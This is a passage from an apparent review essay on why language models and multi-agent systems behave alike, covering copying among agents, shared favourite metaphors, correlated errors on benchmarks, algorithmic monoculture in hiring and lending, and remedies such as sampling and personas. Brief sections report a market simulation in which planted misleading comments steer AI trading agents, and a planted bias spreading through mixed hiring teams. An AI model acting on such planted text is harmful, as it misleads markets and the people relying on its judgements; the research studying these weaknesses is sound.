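The experiment by Jha and colleagues is closer to EVOC and includes a comparison group that could not copy. Ten copies of a model chose among 25 options over 100 rounds, and each option had a fixed average payoff. Agents in the solo groups could learn about an option's payoff only by trying it, while agents in the social groups could also look at another agent's last choice and payoff.

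In 93.2 per cent of the cases that allowed a comparison, agents running GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, copied an option that was better on average than the best one they had found alone. Yet the social groups tried far fewer options than the solo groups and earned 20.7 per cent less over the run. Shared weights cannot explain the difference in variety, because the solo groups also consisted of copies of one model. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that reading other agents' results narrows what a group does.

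Copying does not always lower earnings. A simple program that followed a fixed rule for when to observe others earned more than the same program working alone. The other two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, earned about as much in social groups as in solo ones. When Jha and colleagues blocked observation on 15 per cent of turns and made agents test something new instead, the social groups still did not earn more than the solo groups.

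In a second experiment, agents exchanged skill files. One model found useful skills sooner when it could see its peers' files, and another spent a third less on learning. But by the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions. As in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment with people, skills with a shared origin could still differ, because agents kept revising what they had copied.

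He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's search game with 16 copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. Each agent saw where its three neighbours in a network had searched and what they had earned there. The agents' copying depended only weakly on these earnings. They also shared a tendency to start at the centre of the map, so their neighbours had little new to show them. Adding a sentence that told the agents to choose their first point at random raised earnings by more than three times the estimated difference between the networks. The agents did better in networks with shorter paths, as people had, only when they were given this instruction.

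In some simulations described as social learning, the language models do not directly copy one another. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that harvest a shared resource. The simple rule-based agents copied the strategies of agents with higher payoffs, while the language-model agents only read about others' results and decided how to use that information. The language-model agents also proposed and voted on a rule for the group, and the program sent the winning rule to all of them. This is close to broadcasting, but the study measured how long the resource lasted and how efficiently the agents used it, not how varied their behaviour was.

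### Selection without reading

A population can also lose variety when someone replaces unsuccessful agents with versions of successful ones. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their standing instructions and never saw each other's work. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with an agent that had a reworded version of a profitable agent's instructions.

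In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and in another they paid for the length of their output. In a control condition without selection, the program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with reworded versions of other random agents.

| | Accuracy in the last round | Original agents with descendants | Share of the largest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 94% | 5.1 | 47% |
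| Charges for length | 10% | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 67% | 6.7 | 32% |

In the control condition, which had no selection, chance alone left an average of only 6.7 of the 20 original agents with descendants at the end. The market that charged for length replaced agents at almost the same rate, so selection is probably why far fewer of its original agents had descendants. In the market with fines, fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt, yet slightly fewer original agents had descendants than in the control condition.

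Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for length but not for wrong answers. Shorter answers left out the working that the model needed to get the arithmetic right. This resembles the hitchhiking described earlier, but here brevity and inaccuracy are linked by how the model works, not just by occurring together. No agent knew that the selection was taking place, whereas Willis and colleagues' simulated users compared their results before switching models.

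### Experiments on leaders

No published experiment with language-model agents seems to have varied only the number of leaders or how many agents can see them. The closest is by Passaro and colleagues, who simulated naming games among 10,000 agents using probabilities extracted from four models. In one type of network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, while a few had up to 100. The researchers placed committed agents in different positions and measured how many it took to overturn an established name. The median was 3 per cent of the population when the committed agents had the most neighbours, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest neighbours.

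These numbers correspond to similar shares of the places in the games. The program picks a random link for each game, so an agent with ten times as many neighbours plays ten times as often. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 neighbours each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16 per cent of the places. The least-connected 35 per cent fill about 17 per cent. In the typical case, committed agents therefore needed to fill roughly a sixth of all places, wherever they were in the network. This suggests that a prominent agent is powerful mainly because it takes part in more exchanges. Results varied widely around the medians, however, since a handful of committed agents could displace some names, while others lasted until nearly all agents were committed.

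The study shows how visibility helps an agent influence which name the group adopts, but not whether visibility reduces the number of names, because the groups usually ended up with one name anyway.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of DeepSeek-V3 copies that discussed ideas and wrote research proposals. Some groups were led by a senior expert whom junior agents were supposed to follow, some had only junior researchers, and some had no assigned roles. Proposals from the groups with a leader were more alike than those from the junior groups, but about as alike as those from groups without roles. The leader's apparent effect on variety therefore depends on which leaderless groups are used for comparison.

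The instructions also differed, because the junior agents in one condition were told to defer to the expert. Chen and colleagues measured variety mainly across separate discussions, each with its own leader. Those groups had no contact, so any similarity between them came from the model, the topic and the instructions, not from a leader they could all see. Within a discussion, the variety of ideas increased over the rounds.

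*Corrupting Ties* (2026) compares five ways of connecting five copies of a model. In one, a central agent decides first and sends its decision to the other four, they reply, and the central agent then makes the final decision. In another, all five agents are connected to one another and decide by majority vote. A difference in results between these two setups could come from the central agent's visibility or from its power to make the final decision.

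A cleaner experiment would give 100 copies of a model the same instructions and a task with several equally good solutions. Before choosing a solution, every agent in one group would read the same leader's answer, while each agent in a second group would read an answer from a different, randomly chosen agent. Both groups would read the same amount, so any difference in variety would be due to the leader. A third group that read nothing would show how similar the agents' choices were to begin with.

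## Similar behaviour without copying

Two models can act alike even if neither runs the other's weights, trains on its answers or reads its messages. Their developers may have collected much the same web pages, used the same training methods and paid people with similar tastes to rate answers. Many questions also have a correct answer, which any good model will tend to give. Each of these is a common cause, meaning something that makes the models alike by affecting each of them separately.

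### Predictions of the two explanations

Suppose models from three companies all recommend the same payment service. The first model may have happened to favour it and the other two learned the preference from its answers, or all three may have learned it from the same programming forums. Their current answers would look the same either way, but other evidence could distinguish the two explanations.

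| | Copying from a leader | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are most alike | The leader and each follower | Any pair |
| Which habits they share | Any, including useless and unusual ones | Mostly correct answers and habits common in human writing |
| When the similarity begins | After the leader's answers become available | Possibly before the leader exists |
| What happens when the leader changes | Followers change later | Nothing |

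Both explanations can be true at once. People post a leading model's answers on the web, and other developers collect them with other web text as training data. A new model can then pick up the leading model's habits even though nobody chose to copy it.

### Similar answers to open questions

Good models can give similar answers because they all get the question right. Questions without a correct answer remove this common cause of similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 such queries from real conversations with chatbots, including requests for slogans, stories and product descriptions. They gave 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each query from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. Two identical texts have a similarity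 of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues found that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors for time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

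The similarity extends across companies, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. The study provides little other evidence about causes because it samples finished models, many of whose developers keep their training secret, and a similarity score cannot show which of two models influenced the other. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes and leave the question to later work.

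### How much similarity the query creates

Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different queries as a baseline, and these have almost nothing in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same query share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. They therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different queries.

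Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data the share was 61 per cent, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models repeat each other's ideas more than the query alone would explain, but a score of 0.8 is much less remarkable than it looks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model sort the metaphors for time by idea. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original study. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the original answers, so it was hardly a second main metaphor. Of the 617 new answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river. The researchers put the effective number of metaphors in these answers at 1.86, using a formula that gives rare metaphors more weight than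 1/Σp² does. Time was an unusually favourable example of similarity, though, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

People have also used the river as a metaphor since at least Heraclitus. Neither study compares the models with people who answered the same query. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. Results from other tasks suggest that people vary more than models. In Ballestero and colleagues' coordination games, for example, two people matched much less often than two different models did.

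Common causes could produce even this gap. Suppose 40 per cent of people compare time to a river, 20 per cent to a thief and 10 per cent to each of four other things. Two people chosen at random would then make the same comparison 24 per cent of the time. If two companies train models on these people's texts, and later training sharpens each model's preferences by squaring the shares and rescaling them to add up to 1, both models choose the river 67 per cent of the time. They then match each other 48 per cent of the time, although neither learned anything from the other.

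### Favourites before later training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for such preferences in base models, before any post-training. They tested models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba with a prompt that began in the friendly tone of a chatbot and ended with an unfinished metaphor. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, Meta's Llama chose a river in 87 per cent of answers, while the other two chose a thief in 85 and 76 per cent.

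These favourites existed before the companies trained their models to act as assistants, so that training cannot have introduced them. The most likely source is the human writing that all three learned from. But base models may also have learned from chatbots' answers on the web, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that the training data for Alibaba's Qwen3 included a good deal of assistant-like text.

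Fortier and colleagues then trained the Llama base model on 950 ordinary instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors about other subjects. This was enough to bring out a clear favourite metaphor for four of the five topics they studied. Adding a single example of each topic's favourite raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent. A single example of an absurd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect. They conclude that this kind of training amplifies existing favourites but does not introduce new ones.

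They also found, however, that five to seven repetitions of the absurd metaphor for time were enough for the model to learn it, though these made up less than 1 per cent of the training examples. A habit that runs through thousands of a teacher's answers appears far more often. The experiment therefore shows that models can share favourites without copying, but it doesn't rule out copying as the source of habits that no base model has.

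### What models share and what they keep

If most models followed one leader, their similarity should extend to arbitrary features of their answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open queries with 25 measures of content and style. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter)/(D_random − D_intra),

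where D is the average distance between two answers: from one model to the same query (intra), from different models to the same query (inter), or drawn at random from all models and queries (random). N is 1 if different models are as alike as copies of one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random answers.

| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Overall content, by embedding | 0.905 |
| Content compared sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
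| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Overlap in short phrases | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.101 |

The value for embeddings is high partly because of the weak comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, since random answers usually concern different subjects. The low values are more informative because distillation also passes on a teacher's greetings, so widespread copying from one leader should have made openings and closings more alike. But this is only moderate evidence against copying, because a developer can easily give a model a new greeting afterwards.

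Studies of change over time disagree in a similar way. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) measured variety with embeddings and found that it fell significantly over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell by 10 per cent when they measured it with embeddings but rose by 9.6 per cent when they compared content sentence by sentence. Differences in closings rose by 169 per cent. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them, while answers from the same model mostly became more alike.

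The sentence-by-sentence measure is more trustworthy here because it had a correlation of 0.61 with eight human raters' judgements of similar meaning, compared with 0.42 for embeddings. But most of the models were small, and leading models may have developed differently.

Training methods can also make models more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which start from different base models. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after training on example answers and fell to 0.172 after further training on preferences. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have used overlapping data, so the training method may explain only part of the convergence.

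### Choosing the same wrong answer

Shared mistakes are often better evidence of a link between models than shared correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

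On Helm, accuracy predicted this agreement better than a shared developer did. Two models from the same developer agreed about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate pairs from different developers. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rose by 13.5 points, to about 74 per cent. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Distillation is probably most common within a company, so a small effect from sharing a developer suggests that distillation isn't the main source of shared errors.

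Shared training data could hardly explain how closely two models on the Helm leaderboard agreed. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those. Shared weights or a mistake in the leaderboard's records could explain this, but the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

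Mistakes in a test's answer key can make accurate models look alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two strong models are both marked wrong on these 20 because they give the true answer, and both miss 20 others, where they pick wrong options at random. They give the same answer on about 27 of the 40, or 67 per cent. Two weak models that miss the same 20 in the same way and another 280 at random give the same answer on only 38 per cent. The stronger pair agrees more often, although no model copies another. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that removing the 5.5 per cent of its Fermi questions with suspect answers hardly changed the models' average errors, so such mistakes were not the main cause of those errors.

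Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often a tempting one. A trick question can likewise lead many law students to the same wrong answer, even if they have never met.

The format of a test can make models agree more often. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and found that the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a tendency to choose certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Two models that both choose A when unsure will share some wrong answers without sharing any belief. However, the pattern depended on one very small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement between strong models.

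### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability one would expect from their accuracies alone. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with m options,

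c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1).

For two models that are right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 75 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that distillation within a company would not distort the result. On both collections of questions they used, κ was higher among more accurate models. Distillation could still distort this result, because developers can also distil a competitor's model.

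The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. For example, κ between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers used similar instruction data. Such data often contain answers written by another model, so the result is consistent with both copying and a common cause.

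*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested more recent models on judging which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models. The average between a leading model and one with downloadable weights was only 0.07. Unequal accuracy lowers the highest possible correlation, but not as far as 0.07. If one judge is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and another on 30 per cent, the correlation can still reach 0.51.

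The value of 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of either explanation. Open models that learned mainly from the leading ones should share more errors than that, and so should any models that learned from the same web pages. Similar ability seems to matter, as it did on Helm, but it doesn't explain everything. In a second set of comparisons, about safety, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open ones, yet the GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared more errors. The study does not identify the cause.

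The Fermi study offers some support for the idea that shared errors have a cause that affects all models. Among its 15 small models, those from the same family did not clearly share more errors than those from different families. If shared errors came mainly from habits passed on within a company, models from the same family should have shared more of them.

### Agreement from question difficulty alone

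Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Suppose two models take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. On any given question, whether one model is right does not affect whether the other is.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Both right | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| Same result | 82% | 58% | 70% |

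The simple baseline uses only the overall accuracy of 60 per cent and predicts that the models will both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of questions. They actually agree in this way on 70 per cent, and their error correlation is (0.25 − 0.16)/0.24, or about 0.38. A researcher who ignored difficulty could mistake the extra agreement for a sign of copying.

Jo and colleagues therefore used a formula from educational testing, in which model j gives the right response to item i with probability

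Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, and a measures how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the formula also allows for tempting wrong options. When they applied it to the Helm and Hugging Face data, the unexplained agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

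Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of their trend, because κ was about the same for easy and hard questions. However, their baseline treats all the wrong options to a question as equally likely, so it can count agreement caused by one tempting wrong option as similarity between models. Jo and colleagues' formula is better at avoiding this error.

But their formula can also hide copying, because researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If ten students learn the same mistake from a teacher, they all miss the same questions, and the formula attributes their shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no unexplained agreement. They found more when they added models from other companies, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models missed.

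They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so the right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone looking for copying should remove the effect of difficulty as far as possible. Someone combining several models' answers should leave it in, because an error correlation of 0.38 makes ten models equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones, whatever causes the correlation.

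### Monoculture or multiplicity

Researchers who study predictions about people worry about two opposite problems. In a monoculture, every model rejects the same loan applicants, who then cannot get a loan anywhere. With multiplicity, equally accurate models disagree, so whether an applicant gets a loan depends on which model the bank uses. Accuracy alone does not determine which problem occurs. Two models that are each right about 80 per cent of applicants may agree on everyone, or they may disagree on 40 per cent if they are never wrong about the same applicant.

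*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models' predictions were similar, but people rarely got an unfavourable prediction from all of them. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions. One would expect common causes acting on models that differ in other ways to produce this intermediate level of similarity, but partial copying could produce it too.

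### Evidence that would separate the causes

Common causes probably account for much of the similarity in these studies, since base models already share favourites and models tend to make the same errors on difficult questions. Averages over many answers could still hide particular habits that spread by copying.

Optional actions are the most promising evidence of copying, provided that they are rare among unrelated models. Suppose a student model almost always picks up its teacher's habit. If 60 per cent of unrelated models also have that habit, finding it in a second model multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.7. If 5 per cent have it, finding it multiplies the odds by about 20. Yang and colleagues' comparison of Kimi and Claude would therefore be a better test for copying if it gave unusual steps more weight than common ones.

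Correlations between models' errors can also help show whether their similarity comes from a single leader. If a leader is the only link between two followers, and their errors have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the leader's, the correlation between the followers' errors should be about r₁r₂. In Spiro's forecasting data, GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.82 with Claude's and 0.75 with Gemini's. If GPT-4o were the only link, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors should be about 0.61, but it was 0.74. Treating Claude or Gemini as the sole leader doesn't fit the data any better. The test is rough, because all three models' errors include the same outcome and a fourth model could have influenced all three.

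The order of release can rule out some links, since a model cannot have learned a habit from one that did not yet exist. The best test case would be a leading model that suddenly shows an unusual habit after an update, followed months later by some competitors but not others. Qiu and colleagues' comparison is too coarse to detect this sequence because it has only one model per family per year. Even a clear sequence could arise without copying if several developers bought the same new training data at different times.

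Controlled training avoids that problem. The experiments with known teachers described earlier show that student models can acquire a teacher's habits. A fuller test would train three groups of copies of one base model on the same prompts. The first group would get answers from the suspected leader, the second from an unrelated model and the third from people. A habit that appeared in all three groups would probably come from the base model or the prompts, while one that appeared only in the first would come from the leader. Such a test can show what effects copying can have, but finding out whether a particular company copied would still require its training records.

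## What acting alike costs and what restores variety

In EVOC, losing some of several equally good actions does no harm. But companies that use AI compete for the same workers and judge the same applicants, so acting alike can be harmful even when the model they share is good. An error they share can also harm people outside the companies.

### When a better ranking leaves every firm worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives all its users the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than any single evaluator, and the evaluators' errors are independent of one another. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

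Suppose two firms have one vacancy each and there are three candidates. One candidate is excellent and worth 100 to the firm that hires her, and the other two are worth nothing extra. An evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60 per cent of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 80 per cent of the time and last otherwise. The table shows what a firm gets on average.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
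|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42 | 36 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56 | 40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, each gets 40, instead of the 42 each would get if both used independent evaluators. The algorithm misses the excellent candidate 20 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her. Two independent evaluators would both miss her only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The firms' total would be highest, at 92, if just one of them used the algorithm.

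Earlier warnings about monoculture mostly concerned sudden failures, as when one disease destroys a whole crop. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the loss occurs in normal conditions. They proved that for evaluators of any accuracy, there is a somewhat better algorithm that both firms would choose even though this leaves them worse off overall. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. It also requires that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

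The losses they calculated were small. One case with two firms and three candidates lost about 4 per cent, and one with three firms lost about 0.2 per cent (0.551 per firm instead of 0.552). With some patterns of error there was no loss. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when no firm can gain by switching to another ranking, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms get. In the example above, it is 92/80, or 1.15 times. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Rankings with a strong bias against some candidates can break the second assumption, and then the loss has no fixed limit. Even when both assumptions hold, the result is only mildly reassuring, because it still allows a loss of up to half the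 best possible total.

### The same person rejected everywhere

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three should wrongly reject the same 0.1 per cent. If all three wrongly reject the same 2 per cent, the measure is 20.

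Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on credit and census data to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some sets, the models all learned from the same people's records, and in others they learned from different people's records. Both kinds of set had nearly identical error rates, but models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often. Checking only each model's accuracy would have missed this, and checking by racial group would have missed most of it, because the failures coincided much more for individuals than for groups.

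Sharing a large base model had mixed effects. Image classifiers that started from CLIP, a widely used image model, had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of that small collection. For text, failures coincided most when developers left the shared model's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer.

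*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues in response that a shared ranking does not leave more people without work. If 90 firms have one vacancy each and 100 people apply, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. When they do share one, the first firm to hire takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. The shared ranking changes which ten people go without a job, and it may make discrimination easier to detect because the outcome follows from a single list.

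This argument is convincing for jobs, where the number of places is roughly fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans, where it seems less certain because a bank can decide to lend less. They concede that it fails for film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. It should also fail for fraud detection. No bank has a quota of payments to approve, so if every bank's system rejects the same honest customer's payments, no other customer gains.

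### Benefits of agreement

Sharing a model also has advantages. If all firms use one ranking and make their offers at the same time, a candidate who gets one offer gets them all and can take the job she likes best. Copies of a model are good at coordinating without communicating, as they did in Ballestero and colleagues' games. A correction to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found both a benefit and a drawback of agreement in a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value starts at 100, rises to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. The AI agents see the price and an imprecise estimate of the value, then buy, sell or wait. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. All other traders act at random.

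The price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more random traders with copies of a language model. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the copies read the estimate correctly, so their agreement moved the price quickly toward the true value.

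In another experiment, every agent also received eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average gap in a market of AI agents grew to between five and seven times the gap in a market of only random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments, only 68 per cent of orders from the Gemini agents did so, 54 per cent from Haiku and 42 per cent from Sonnet.

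Much of this damage may come from the shared comments rather than the shared weights. The researchers did not test a market with several models, or one in which each agent read different comments. Every model they tried was misled when tested separately, so a mixture of them would probably have been misled too. The simulation also had no traders who checked the comments and profited by betting against the crowd, as some would in a real market.

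### Why a shared error does not average out

Rearranging the earlier formula for the variance of a group's average error gives

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding agents shrinks only the second term, so the errors they share remain.

A better model can therefore make a group perform worse. Suppose copies of a weaker model each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Copies of a stronger model have half the variance, but their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

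| Agents | Variance of the average, weaker model | Variance of the average, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

A company that tests one agent at a time would choose the stronger model, which is the right choice for fewer than six agents. With more than six, the weaker model is the better choice because its agents' errors, though larger, cancel out more.

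Ross and colleagues looked for this pattern in the trading decisions of seven models across 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared what remained. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, but sharing a developer made no clear difference. Averaging over more and more models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010.

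This supports one half of the argument, that similarity rises with capability. The study does not establish the other half, that the product ρσ² rises too, because better models may also make smaller errors. The remainder also includes the models' reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions as well as their errors, and two capable models may react alike because both reactions are sensible. The statistical evidence is also weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, since each model appears in six of them.

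### More leading models

Some remedies affect the errors that models share, while others change only the wording of their answers. If only the wording changes, a reader may take the same mistake from several models for independent confirmation.

Variety recovered in Gabora's run with five leaders, and using more models also makes errors less alike. But the correlation between different models' errors was still about 0.4 in the betting experiment, and a planted bias still spread through Ganesh and colleagues' mixed hiring teams. Ross and colleagues partly explain why mixing has limits. They divide agents' shared behaviour into a part that comes from the model family and a part that comes from circumstances all agents face, such as the same news. Mixing families reduces only the first part.

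How a group uses its models also matters. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates ranked by imprecise estimates of their quality. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that all used one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best when they all used the average of the independent estimates. This gave every firm the same ranking, which removed all variety in their judgements but combined the information from all the estimates.

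Averaging works less well with AI models. A single estimate in the simulation had a typical error of 0.5. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces that to about 0.16, but only to 0.34 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Paying for ten evaluations of each candidate could also cancel the saving that made the algorithm attractive.

### More random sampling

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, investigated why random sampling adds so little variety. They report, for example, that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

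In the 14 models tested, a few valid fragments usually had most of the probability of coming next in a text, followed by a long tail of valid and invalid fragments mixed together. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so it produces nonsense along with rare but valid answers. Many systems therefore discard all fragments ranked below some cutoff. Loosening the cutoff to keep more valid fragments also lets in more invalid ones.

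These losses multiply over a long answer. If a strict cutoff keeps 80 per cent of the valid options at each of ten steps, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the valid answers remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that no cutoff rule can avoid this trade-off when it arises at many steps. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid fragments above invalid ones. The researchers used another language model to judge validity, though they checked its judgements against people's.

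Sampling can lead copies of a model to make different errors, but only when the model spreads probability across several answers. If it assigns 99 per cent of the probability to one wrong answer, nearly all copies will give that answer.

### Different instructions and personas

An easier remedy is to tell each copy to take on a different identity. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the cultural identities of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The agents answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. The researchers measured how far apart two agents' answers were on average, on a scale where 100 is the greatest possible disagreement. For the comparison with people, they used the most common answer in each country.

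| Source of answers | Variety score |
|---|---|
| People in the five countries | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most varied of 18 models | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, the least varied | 20.4 |

The comparison with people is only approximate. A country's most common answer hides all disagreement within the country, but it can also exaggerate the difference between two countries, for example if 51 per cent choose an answer in one and 49 per cent in the other. Random sampling also raises the models' scores, and it produced scores of 7 to 15 by itself. But the score is based on squared differences, so independent noise of 10 would raise a true distance of 30 only to about 32.

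How closely the agents matched their own countries was almost unrelated to how varied the group was (correlation −0.12). A developer who tested each persona separately could therefore find them all fairly realistic and still have a uniform group. Giving the agents different models helped slightly. Xu and colleagues calculated the result for all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five identities, and the most varied combination scored only 1.65 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

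Each agent then answered again after seeing the other four agents' answers. Variety fell with every model tested, by 1.27 points on average, and up to four more rounds did not restore it. This loss is small compared with the gap of at least eight points that existed before the agents saw one another's answers, so keeping them apart would recover little of the missing variety.

Questions about values have no right answers, so the study can't show whether personas lead to different errors, as distinct roles did to some extent in the betting experiment.

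### Asking for several answers at once

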